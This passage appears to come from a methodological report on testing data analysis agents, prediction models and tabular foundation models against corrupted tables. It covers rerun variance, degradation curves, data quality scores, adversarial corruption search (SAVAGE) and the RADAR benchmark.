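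Studies disagree on whether different harmless edits have similar effects. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found largely equivalent effects across different kinds of meaning-preserving edit, and an earlier benchmark of table questions found no kind that was consistently hardest. These results suggest that harmless edits mostly act as random noise, in which case a simple placebo should be enough. But Shi and colleagues found large differences between edits, with shuffled rows among the mildest. It is therefore safer to choose a placebo that resembles the fault in size and position. For instance, if the fault overwrites twenty incomes, the placebo could rewrite twenty incomes in the same column from "70" to "70.0".

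Reruns vary much more when a model works over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0, where the output should in theory be identical. In practice, the software that runs the model introduces tiny numerical differences, which can change a word early on and lead the agent to a different solution.

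A data analysis agent also works in steps, so it probably behaves more like these agents than like the models Chen and colleagues tested. A 3-point fall between one clean run and one corrupted run is therefore weak evidence that the fault had any effect.

### Measures of the fall, on 100 tasks

Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 tasks on the clean tables and 60 on the corrupted ones. These totals don't show how many individual tasks had a different outcome, but a second table can.

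| | Solved when corrupted | Failed when corrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved when clean | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Failed when clean | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

There are at least four ways to report this result.

| Measure | Calculation | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute fall | 80 − 60 = 20 points | The starting level: a fall from 25 to 5 is also 20 points |
| Relative fall | 20 / 80 = 25% | Tasks that changed in opposite directions |
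| Conditional failure rate | 24 / 80 = 30% | The 4 tasks that came right, and failures that would have happened anyway |
| Conditional failures beyond a rerun | (24 − 6) / 80 = 22.5% | Which failures the fault caused |

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), a study of noisy text, uses the relative fall in accuracy, (clean accuracy − accuracy at rate r) / clean accuracy. It gives the range as 0 to 1, but the value can be negative because a system sometimes scores higher on corrupted data.

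The conditional failure rate covers only tasks that the system could do before the fault, so each system is measured on a different set of tasks. On one of the two sources that Shi and colleagues used, the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a conditional failure rate of 34.9%, about twice GPT-5.5's 17.0%. But the small model lost less accuracy across all the original questions (8.1 points against 9.2) because it had solved fewer of them to begin with, so neither figure can be interpreted without the clean score.

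The last measure in the table requires rerunning the solved tasks on the clean tables. Suppose 6 of the 80 fail this time. Some tasks were first solved partly by luck. A system that solves a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the first run and then a 50% chance of failing the next, even without a fault. Subtracting those 6 failures from the 24 on the corrupted tables leaves 18 to attribute to the fault, or 22.5% of the 80 tasks.

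This is a difference between two rates, so it doesn't identify which 18 tasks failed because of the fault. It also assumes that no task would have failed both by chance and because of the fault. If the two act independently, some tasks would have failed for both reasons, and the fault alone would cause 18 / 74, or 24.3%, of tasks to fail.

The 20 tasks that failed on the clean tables also need a rerun. If 4 of them succeed when rerun on the same clean tables, the 4 apparent improvements in the corrupted run are unsurprising. The rerun score is then 74 + 4 = 78, 18 points above the corrupted score.

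A significance test can check whether the change is larger than chance would explain. McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose results changed, here 24 in one direction and 4 in the other. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 5,600 tests. The size of the fall is much less certain, because with 100 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 30 points.

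### Degradation curves

A result at one fault rate leaves out how the system got there. Here are two invented systems:

| Fault rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, tasks solved | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| System B, tasks solved | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

Both systems show the same 20-point fall when tested only at 40%, and System B looks immune when tested only at 20%. Plotting all five results gives a degradation curve, which shows that System A gets steadily worse while System B has a threshold between 30% and 40%. More tests between those two rates would locate the threshold more precisely.

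Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, summarizes a curve by the area between it and the clean baseline. If p(e) is the score at fault rate e, p₀ is the clean score and E is the highest rate, the formula is

area = ∫₀ᴱ (p(e) − p₀) de / (p₀ × E)

The result is the average relative change over the whole range. Joining the points above with straight lines gives −12.5% for System A and −3.1% for System B. Because many different curves can have the same area, Maurino also calculates the correlation between fault rate and score, and the slope of each rising or falling stretch.

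A model's score can rise as well as fall as the fault rate increases. Maurino trained 14 kinds of model on records of 12,330 online shopping sessions, with fault rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and 30 random seeds. In one test he added outliers to the time that visitors spent on administrative pages. The F1 score of a simple model trained by stochastic gradient descent, a method that adjusts the model a little at a time, rose and stayed high up to 60%, then collapsed. On the same data, a neural network's score fell sharply up to 40% but had almost fully recovered by 80%, so a test at 80% alone would have found almost no effect.

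Five rates are still few. Some of Maurino's slopes are based on only two points, and he treats these as showing only direction. His significance test also compares the clean scores only with those at 80%, so it could discard a curve that dips in the middle and then recovers.

When the right answer comes from a recovered table, the tester has to recalculate it at every fault rate. Higher rates usually force the analyst to drop more rows, which changes the correct answer. Eventually the remaining data may not support any answer, and the correct response is then to refuse.

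### Repeating both the faults and the runs

Chance enters a corruption test twice: in where the faults land and in how the model responds. The tester can average over both by drawing D different sets of faults and running the system R times on each. If σ_d is the standard deviation between fault draws and σ_r is the standard deviation between runs on the same table, the standard error of the average is

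√(σ_d² / D + σ_r² / (D × R))

Suppose σ_d is 5 points, σ_r is 3 points and the tester can afford 100 runs.

| Fault draws | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6 points |

Running the same corrupted table 100 times gives a precise result for that table but little information about the fault type in general. Spreading the runs over many randomly corrupted tables is more efficient, but the tester needs at least two runs on some of them to separate variation between runs from variation between tables.

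Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho published a protocol for measuring the variation between runs on data science tasks in *One Run Is Not Enough* (November 2026). They call it a Monte Carlo protocol, after the method of estimating a quantity by repeating a random process many times. Their benchmark has 100 questions from undergraduate statistics courses at the University of Edinburgh, covering 16 datasets and three levels of difficulty. They asked 41 of the questions 100 times each under identical settings.

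Each response gets a score from 0 to 3. It earns one point for finishing, one for the right answer and one for code that runs and solves the problem. Code that doesn't run as it stands earns half a point instead. Ni and colleagues measure instability as the standard deviation of the 100 scores, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, and treat values above 0.3 as significant.

The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, ranged from perfectly stable to nearly random. On tasks that prepare data for analysis, instability was 0 for easy questions, 0.66 for medium ones and 0.81 for hard ones. It reached 0.99 for medium questions about charts and 1.00 for hard questions about fitting prediction models. At those two highest levels, the runs split almost evenly between full marks and failure.

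Even a response that starts well can go wrong later. On one question about whether a mean equals 10, every response chose a suitable statistical test, but only 72% got the test statistic, p-value or critical region right.

These figures come from models that OpenAI has since replaced, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that newer models are equally unstable. They also didn't add any faults, so their protocol covers only the unchanged rerun. A corruption test could apply the protocol to the clean, placebo and corrupted tables, with a new draw of faults for each batch of runs.

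The number of runs should depend on the size of the effect. For a single task, the standard error of the success rate is at most 5 percentage points with 100 runs and at most 10 with 25 runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of agents on one coding task, about 21 runs of each version were enough to detect a model upgrade, but telling similar agents apart would take 39 to 113.

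*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) estimates how reliable one run is. Across four tasks, the choice of agent configuration explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained much of the rest. If a single run has reliability ρ, the average of k runs has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.394, that is 76% for five runs and 87% for ten.

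The same paper found that 42% of the combinations of configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others. A tester who scores only finished runs could therefore miss a fault that makes an agent crash. It is better to report the completion rate and count unfinished runs as failures in the main score.

### Threats to validity

The "clean" material may itself contain errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one and 62.8% of the publicly checkable examples in the other. One question asked about enrollment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference answer also counted kindergarten. After experts corrected 100 examples, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, and its rank rose from seventh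 to first among 16 systems.

Errors in the reference answers distort the comparison between clean and corrupted results, even when a tester subtracts one score from the other. If a wrong reference answer causes a correctly solved task to be marked as failed on the clean data, that task can't count as broken later. The errors also distort relative measures. For example, a 20-point fall is 32% of a baseline of 62 but 25% of a baseline of 81. The remedy is to have experts check the tables, questions and answers before the tester adds any faults. If checking everything costs too much, the tester can correct a random sample and see whether the results change.

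A fault can also miss the columns that the task uses, in which case a high score is no evidence that the system can handle that type of fault. Gu and colleagues avoid this by placing each fault in cells that matter to the question. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check that measures the finished table and rejects it if the intended pattern is too weak or ambiguous.

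A fault in the data may never reach the model when an agent does the analysis. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) corrupts the results that agents get from tools such as Python, and records the share of runs in which the agent received at least one altered result. Suppose 30 of 100 runs receive a fault and 15 of those fail because of it. The fault causes failures in 15% of all runs and 50% of the runs that received it. Both percentages are useful, because the first may be higher for an agent that looks at more of the data and so encounters more faults, and the second covers only runs that received a fault, which may not be typical.

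Several repairs may be defensible. In the income example, an analyst could drop the row and report 50, or fill the gap with the average income of the other four people in region B and report 52.5. The tester can specify the repair rule in the question or accept a list of answers. Gu and colleagues' framework allows several recovered tables for this reason. But the list of accepted answers should exclude those from analyses that ignored available information.

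A list may not be practical for open-ended analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had language models carry out 4,946 analyses across three datasets, specifying the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate each time. An AI auditor approved 3,303 of them, but on one dataset, about television news and political views, even the approved analyses disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. For such questions, the tester can run many analyses on both the clean and corrupted tables and compare the two distributions of results. The prompts should be identical, because the instructions alone can change the conclusions. In the study, a prompt that encouraged the model to search for support produced 34 to 66 percentage points more "supported" conclusions than a skeptical one, depending on the dataset.

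Finally, the original dataset may have been in the model's training data. Some of Bertran and colleagues' early runs repeated published findings instead of analyzing the data. Memorized data can exaggerate the drop in score after corruption by raising the score on the clean dataset, or hide the drop by supplying a value that the corruption removed. If a model still answers 55 when the corrupted table supports only 50, it may be reproducing the original result.

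Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tested whether models had already seen a dataset. They hid some of a row's values and asked models to pick the right ones from five options, or asked which of five rows was real. They found evidence of prior exposure in four of eight well-known public datasets. Their basic criterion is beating random guessing, but a model might do that with general knowledge, so they also use stronger baselines based on how common each value is. They also repeat the questions on altered tables, such as one with anonymous column names and categories. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which performance fell to near-random levels after researchers removed or randomized such cues.

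The most direct way to prevent a model from answering from memory is to use private or newly collected tables. A tester who has to use a public table can follow Jia and colleagues and inject a pattern that determines the answer, such as a new relationship between two columns, so that knowing the original table isn't enough. If the questions end up in training data, a new random seed produces fresh ones.

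## Experiments on trained prediction models

A tester can corrupt a prediction model's training data, its test data or both, and the results can differ greatly depending on which. Suppose a lender's model has learned that people with very low incomes tend to default. If a fault overwrites a new applicant's income with -1, the model will treat the applicant as extremely poor. But if -1 had also replaced the incomes of random borrowers in the training data, the model could have learned that -1 is unrelated to default.

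*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) compared three designs, each representing a real situation.

| Corrupted data | Situation |
|---|---|
| Training only | A company trains on cheap records, such as labels from crowd workers, and experts check the data it tests on |
| Test only | A company trains on carefully prepared data, but the records that arrive once the model is in use are worse |
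| Both | The same process collects the training data and the later records, with the same faults |

Corrupting the outcomes in the test data does not change a model's predictions, but it makes their scores less accurate, because the predictions are checked against those outcomes. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and a tester flips a random 20% of the recorded answers, its measured accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Budach and colleagues found that 20% more wrong labels in the test data made F1 scores look up to about 10% worse than they were. Errors like this could lead a company to scrap a good model.

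### Six kinds of damage to nine datasets

Budach and colleagues used nine datasets, with between 1,000 and 15,157 rows, and 15 algorithms. Three datasets were for classification (predicting a category, such as whether a phone customer will leave), three were for regression (predicting a number, such as a house price) and three were for clustering (grouping similar rows without knowing the right groups). The researchers damaged one aspect of the data at a time, mostly at rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They rated the effects as follows:

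| Damage | Classification | Regression | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several names for one category | Low | Low | Low |
| Missing values | High | High | High |
| Wrong values in the input columns | High | High | High |
| Wrong outcomes | High | High | Low |
| Exact duplicates | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Unequal class sizes | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

These ratings don't show how much the results differed between the three designs. When only the training data had missing values, most classification models had no significant loss in performance below about 40% missing. When only the test data had them, scores fell faster and ended below those of a model that always predicts the most common class. Missing values in both sets did less harm than missing values in the test data alone.

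Some of this is probably due to how Budach and colleagues represented missing values. Many algorithms can't handle empty cells, so they filled them with placeholders, such as -1 for an age or "empty" for a film genre. The experiment therefore tested disguised missing values. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so a placeholder directly changes the prediction. If the weight on age is 0.5, replacing an age of 40 with -1 moves the prediction by 20.5, and replacing it with -1000 moves it by 520. In regression, linear models were the worst affected when the placeholders appeared only in the test data. The researchers note that other placeholders could have given different results, but they didn't compare any.

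The fault rate also means different things in different columns. When the researchers added wrong values at a setting of 20%, they changed one in five entries in each categorical column. But they added noise to every entry in each numeric column, and the setting controlled only the size of the noise. At 20%, the noise had a standard deviation of about 45% of the column's average. Because they corrupted both kinds of column together, it's impossible to tell from the results which kind caused the damage.

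Very high rates can be misleading too. One of the clustering datasets, about forests, consists mainly of columns with two possible values. Replacing every value in such a column with a different one swaps the zeros and ones, which preserves the information. At 100%, one algorithm's score almost returned to its clean level. Similarly, if a tester gives each category one alternative name, the confusion is greatest when half the rows use it and disappears when every row does, because the category then simply has a new name.

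The drop in clustering scores is also easy to misread. Clustering algorithms don't use the outcome column, so wrong outcomes can't change the groups they find. The scores fell because the researchers compared those groups with the corrupted outcomes instead of the true ones.

The study is still the best of these for comparing fault types, since it applies the same procedure to many datasets and models. But all its missing values are missing completely at random. The researchers also left almost all the algorithms at their default settings, so a company that tunes its models might see smaller effects.

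### Loan records that seem to improve with damage

In his credit-risk study, Maurino corrupted only the loan records used for training. Most of his models then got better at identifying defaulters. The next table gives their F1 scores at fault rates of 30% and 50%.

| Model | Clean | Wrong labels | Duplicates | Missing values | Outliers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
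| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.88 |
| Extra trees | 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.61 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
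| Naive Bayes | 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.35 |
| Decision tree | 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| Support vector machine | 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.42 |

The last three columns are averages over tests that each corrupted one column of the loan data. Maurino's own tables for these faults label both rates as 50%, but his text gives them as 30% and 50%, so the table labels are probably a misprint. He lists a tenth model, quadratic discriminant analysis, but gives no results for it.

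Wrong labels were the only fault that lowered every model's score at both rates. At 50%, a label is as likely to be wrong as right, so the models have nothing to learn from. Three of them scored about 0.30, the same as a coin toss. A coin toss would find half of the defaulters, and about 21.8% of the people it picked would be defaulters, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.218 × 0.5 / 0.718 = 0.30. The models that scored zero identified almost no defaulters.

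A 30% rate is also more severe than it sounds, because most borrowers repay. If the flips are spread evenly, about 39% of the training rows will be labeled "default", and only about four in ten of those will be real defaults.

Maurino suggests that the other faults raise scores because a mild disturbance stops a model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. This can happen, but it seems unlikely to explain such large gains. With 30% duplicates, the F1 score of linear discriminant analysis, a simple method, rose from 0.826 to 0.963, although repeating some of the training rows gives the model no new information about who defaults. To score 0.963, it would have to find at least 93% of defaulters, even if every default it predicted were correct. It found 72% on the clean data.

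The rise probably didn't come from copies of training rows ending up in the test data, which can inflate scores. Maurino describes splitting the data before corrupting it, and scores also rose with noise and missing values, which create no copies. The top three models in the table improved under all four of these faults. This suggests that something else differed between the clean and corrupted runs, such as how the software prepared the data. A placebo could settle the question by sending the clean table through the corruption program with the fault rate set to zero, then training the models again. If their scores still rise, the faults aren't the cause.

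The support vector machine found only 9% of defaulters on the clean data, so almost any change that made it predict default more often would raise its F1 score. The neural network's score fell to nearly zero when one column had missing values. A network trained without that column should do much better, so the drop probably has more to do with how the software handled blanks than with the lost information. The damage from wrong labels fits the findings of Budach and colleagues, but the improvements need repeating before anyone relies on them.

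### Damaged patient records and data quality scores

Once a model is in use, its owner often has to wait a long time for the true outcomes, but can monitor the quality of the incoming data in the meantime. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) tested whether data quality scores fall when predictions get worse. They wrote a program that calculates 20 scores defined in international standards and tried it on SynTabFall, a synthetic dataset of 745,380 patient records. The task was to predict which patients had fallen, and just under 1% had.

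They trained the model, which combines many small decision trees, on clean data and corrupted only the test data. Their five faults imitate specific accidents:

- A failed data transfer leaves the columns for medical procedures and equipment empty in random rows.
- Nursing assessments are missing for some age groups.
- The patient's fall-risk category is wrong.
- The patient's age is 100 years too low, as if the system had read a birth year of 1926 as 2026.
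- Some of the diagnosis codes contain typos.

The researchers raised the rates of all five together, and the model's ROC-AUC fell steadily.

| Fault rate | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.776 |

At a fault rate of 50%, the model lost about 27% of its advantage over random guessing. Fewer than half the cells actually lost data. The rate applies to each of the 36 damaged columns, but only 63% of the cells in those columns were filled to begin with, so many of the injected blanks fell on cells that were already empty. At the highest rate, 35% of the cells were still filled.

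Some quality scores followed the damage closely, while others barely moved or didn't work at all:

| Quality score | What it checks | Clean | 50% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data accuracy range | Numbers are within the range seen in clean data | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Value occurrence completeness | Each value appears as often as expected | 0.996 | 0.507 |
| Feature completeness | Cells are filled | 0.628 | 0.345 |
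| Risk of data set inaccuracy | Numbers are not outliers | 1.000 | 0.811 |
| Data value distribution | Values have the expected distribution | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| Syntactic data accuracy | Values also appear in clean data | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Record completeness | Rows have no blanks | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Data record consistency | Rows are not duplicates | None | None |
| Semantic consistency | Rules linking two columns hold | None | None |

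The first score halved because age is the only numeric column, and subtracting 100 years put half the ages outside the normal range. Syntactic data accuracy hardly moved because it is an average over 36 columns, and only age and diagnosis contained unfamiliar values. An average drop of 0.025 over 36 columns amounts to about 0.45 in each of those two, so anyone looking at the columns separately would have seen the problem immediately. The wrong fall-risk categories passed the syntactic check because each was a valid category in the wrong row.

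The program reports data record consistency as undefined, not zero, because this metric checks for duplicates only among rows without missing values. Every row in this dataset has at least one missing value, even before corruption. Record completeness therefore started at zero and could not fall. Semantic consistency relies on exact rules learned from the clean data, such as "the same postcode always has the same city", and the program found none.

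Several scores fell along with the model's performance, which is encouraging, but a company can't assume that the scores would predict the loss. Both fell because the fault rate rose, and because the five faults increase together, the test can't show which of them hurt the predictions. Blanks in a column that the model ignores would lower the completeness score without affecting ROC-AUC. A company would need to corrupt one column at a time to learn which warnings matter for its own model.

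### Searching for the worst case

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* that testing with random faults understates the risk. Their program, SAVAGE, searches for the realistic pattern of faults that most harms a chosen measure, such as ROC-AUC or fairness between groups.

1. **Draw a dependency graph.** The graph shows which columns influence where the faults fall. For example, an arrow from insurance status to recorded wage means that wages are more likely to be missing for some kinds of insurance. The graph can also include chance, and a switch that removes whole rows. The user can supply it or let the program search for one.

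2. **Turn the graph into a corruption template.** This is a rule with gaps to fill in, such as "if insurance status is X and age is between L and U, delete the wage with probability p".

3. **Search for the most harmful columns.** The upper level of the search decides which columns belong in the rule. It starts with rules that use one column, keeps the most harmful, adds another column to each and tries again. This method is called beam search.

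4. **Search for the most harmful numbers.** For each rule, the lower level looks for the worst values of L, U and p. It uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new setting on the basis of the results so far.

5. **Measure the harm.** For every setting, the program corrupts the training data, reruns the whole analysis, including any automatic cleaning, and scores the model on clean test data.

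The user can cap the fault rate and rule out patterns that couldn't occur. The program works with any kind of model because it only needs the final score.

Zhu and colleagues compared their search with random corruption on Adult, a well-known dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Both methods deleted values from the same share of rows, and an automatic cleaning program repaired the data before training. The random result is the worst of 100 attempts. The table shows ROC-AUC.

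| Model and corruption | 10% of rows | 30% of rows | 50% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Neural network, SAVAGE | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Random deletion had no visible effect, even at 50%, but deleting 10% of the data in a chosen pattern left logistic regression only slightly better than guessing. Two data-poisoning methods did less harm at 10%, leaving scores of 0.83 and 0.79. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to rank people in the wrong order.

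The search does so much damage partly because its rules can depend on the outcome. On a diabetes dataset, it deleted values for people who had diabetes, had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice. The F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.81 with a fault budget of 10%, and to 0.36 with 30%. Patterns that other researchers designed by hand, without using the outcome, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.87.

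SAVAGE can also break statistical guarantees. Zhu and colleagues tested a method that is supposed to give a range containing the true value at least 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 96.2% of the time after training on clean data, but 91.7% when about 23% of one column was missing in the worst pattern the search found. A version designed to handle missing values fell from 95% to 89%, because it assumes that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the outcome.

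The argument for this kind of test is that real faults usually have causes. For example, a lender may lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables and trained models to predict which cells in a column were missing, using the data in the other columns. The F1 score was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns with missing cells.

This is good evidence against assuming that gaps are random, but weaker evidence that they are harmful. A question about somebody's spouse is blank for single people, which is easy to predict and does little damage. High F1 scores are also easy to get when most of a column is blank. If 90% of the cells are missing, a model that always predicts "missing" scores 0.95.

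The main objection is that finding a worst case doesn't show how likely it is. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried 5,619 dependency graphs, of which 4,885 (87%) lowered ROC-AUC by less than 0.08 and only 16 lowered it by 0.24 or more. This suggests that few of the possible patterns are severe, but it doesn't show how often each one occurs in practice. A single bad form or faulty sensor could produce one of the 16 every day.

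Both sides have a point, and the most useful response is probably to check the real data for the pattern that the search finds. If a lender's missing incomes cluster among the people the harmful rule describes, the reassuring result from random deletion doesn't apply. If they don't, the lender still knows which specific pattern to watch for.

### Models pretrained on many tables

The models described so far learn each dataset from scratch. Tabular foundation models instead learn general patterns from many tables in advance. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that some train on real tables and others only on artificial ones. TabPFN, one of the best known, trained on millions of artificial datasets. An analyst gives it labeled rows from a new table and the rows to predict, and it predicts them without further training. Corrupting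 the training data therefore means corrupting the labeled rows the analyst supplies.

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on artificial data in which only two columns helped predict the outcome. With 1,500 training rows and six irrelevant columns, its ROC-AUC was 0.974. They then widened the table to 512 columns, first with random numbers and then with up to 128 columns derived from the two useful ones. In a separate test with 6,000 rows, they gave up to 35% of the rows the wrong label. ROC-AUC stayed high throughout. They also examined the model's attention weights, which control how much each column influences its calculations. The two useful columns stayed at the top of the ranking as they added random ones.

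These are good results, but the test is fairly easy. The test data was artificial, like the data TabPFN learned from, and real tables rarely have two useful columns surrounded by pure noise. Hu and Ghelichi didn't test missing values or duplicates. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) cites less encouraging earlier work, in which errors distorted TabPFN's results for both corrupted and clean rows.

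*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also tested corrupted inputs at prediction time, using loan records deliberately altered to fool a different neural network. Two foundation models, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, were both 59.6% accurate on the clean records and fell to 19.9% and 22.6% on the altered ones. Two conventional models based on decision trees were more accurate on the clean records but less accurate on the altered ones, falling from 64.6% to 7.8% and from 67.9% to 11.8%. As with SAVAGE, the alterations were chosen to cause damage, so these figures don't measure the effect of ordinary typing errors.

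Overall performance rankings are a poor substitute for a corruption test. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) raised its noise-robustness grade for TabPFN 2.5 from 9 to 10 out of 10 after the model did well on a broad benchmark, but it acknowledges that the benchmark measures overall rank and doesn't isolate the effect of added noise. It also reports that an earlier version, TabPFN v2, had limited applicability when the available columns changed between training and use. A tester should therefore run the same faults on the exact version in question and on a conventional model for comparison.

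### Why fault types have such different effects

Random wrong labels do less harm than many people expect because they preserve the order of the risks. Suppose a borrower's true probability of default is q, and a tester flips a share f of all labels at random. The probability that this borrower's label reads "default" becomes

f + (1 − 2f)q

With 30% of labels flipped, a borrower with a 10% risk appears to have a 34% risk, and one with a 90% risk appears to have a 66% risk. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 32, but the second borrower still looks riskier, so a model with enough data can rank them correctly. At 50%, everybody appears to have a 50% risk and no model can tell them apart. This fits TabPFN's high ROC-AUC with 35% wrong labels and the classification results of Budach and colleagues, where flipping up to 20% of the training labels lowered most algorithms' F1 scores by no more than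 10%. Label errors concentrated in one group, such as the customers of one branch, can change the order and do much more damage.

Missing values do the most harm when training doesn't prepare the model for them, either because they appear only after training or because they depend on the outcome and teach the model a false pattern. Values missing at random from the training data mostly just reduce the amount of information.

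In the regression tests by Budach and colleagues, inconsistent names also did the most damage when they appeared only in the test data. Software commonly turns each category into a separate yes-or-no column. If the training data contains only "New York", a later record that reads "NYC" matches none of the columns, and the model cannot use what it learned about the city. If both names appear in the training data, the model has fewer examples of each but can learn from both.

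Exact duplicates add no information and remove none. They give some rows more weight than others, and a standard formula from survey statistics estimates the cost:

effective number of rows = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If a tester copies 300 of 1,000 rows once, 700 rows have a weight of 1 and 300 have a weight of 2. The effective sample size is 1,300² / 1,900, or about 889, so the table is roughly as informative as one with 889 equally weighted rows, a loss of 11%. This could matter in a small table but would be hard to notice in a large one. In the classification tests by Budach and colleagues, duplicates caused the largest drops on the smallest dataset, which had 1,000 loans. The estimate assumes that the copied rows are chosen at random. If a faulty system duplicates only defaulters, the model will overestimate how common default is.

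Duplicates become a serious problem when copies fall on both sides of the split between training and test data. Suppose the tester makes the 300 copies first and then puts a random 80% of the 1,300 rows in the training data. About 46% of the test rows belong to a pair, and 80% of those have their match in the training data, so about 37% of the test rows also appear in the training data. A model that memorizes its training rows but gets only 70% of new rows right would appear to be 81% accurate, even though the duplicates hadn't improved its predictions on new rows.

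Budach and colleagues split the data before adding duplicates, so that copies of the same row don't end up in both the training and test sets. When the duplicates are already in the table, the tester can remove them before splitting or keep all copies of a row in the same set. Near duplicates need the same treatment but are harder to find, because a search for identical rows misses them.

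## Experiments on language models that compute answers from tables

A prediction model can adjust to a recurring fault during training, but a language model usually first receives a table together with a question about it. It has to spot the fault, choose a repair and calculate the answer in one session. RADAR, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues that includes the taxi fares, is one of the most detailed tests of this ability.

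### The construction of RADAR

Twelve data science experts collected 27 public tables on subjects such as taxi rides, nurses' pay and board games. They cleaned the tables by hand and wrote 53 questions about them. For each question, a team of experts wrote a program that calculates the answer and a corruption function for each fault type that suited the table. Each of the 260 corruption functions changes at most 10% of the rows.

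RADAR's functions corrupt cells needed to answer the question. If a question is about rides longer than six miles, for instance, some of the corrupted rides must be longer than six miles. Because every error in RADAR is meant to spoil an answer, the scores don't measure how often an ordinary error would do so.

Because the faults come from programs, Gu and colleagues could add the same fault to tables of different sizes. They cut the tables to about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and to 5, 10 or 20 columns. The 53 questions, six versions of each table (one clean and five corrupted), four lengths and three widths give 3,816 combinations, of which 2,980 were feasible. The main results come from 313 of these tables, all with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens, which cover every question and every fault type.

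### One taxi question with five faults

The three taxi rides show how the right answer moves with the fault. The question is still the average fare per mile.

| Fault | Change to the table | Simple formula | Answer after the right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3.55 | $3.55 |
| Missing data | Distance of R002 is blank | Error | $3.80 |
| Bad value | Fare of R003 is -1.00 | $2.13 | $3.27 |
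| Outlier | Fare of R001 is 10,000 | $631.32 | $3.58 |
| Inconsistent formatting | Fare of R001 is "$18.50" | Error | $3.55 |
| Inconsistent logic | R002 covers 82 miles in 40 minutes | $2.63 | $3.80 |

The missing, bad and badly formatted values come from the benchmark's illustration, and the other two faults follow its descriptions of those fault types. Of the five faults, an analyst can completely undo only the formatting one. The other four require dropping a ride, so the right answer is no longer $3.55.

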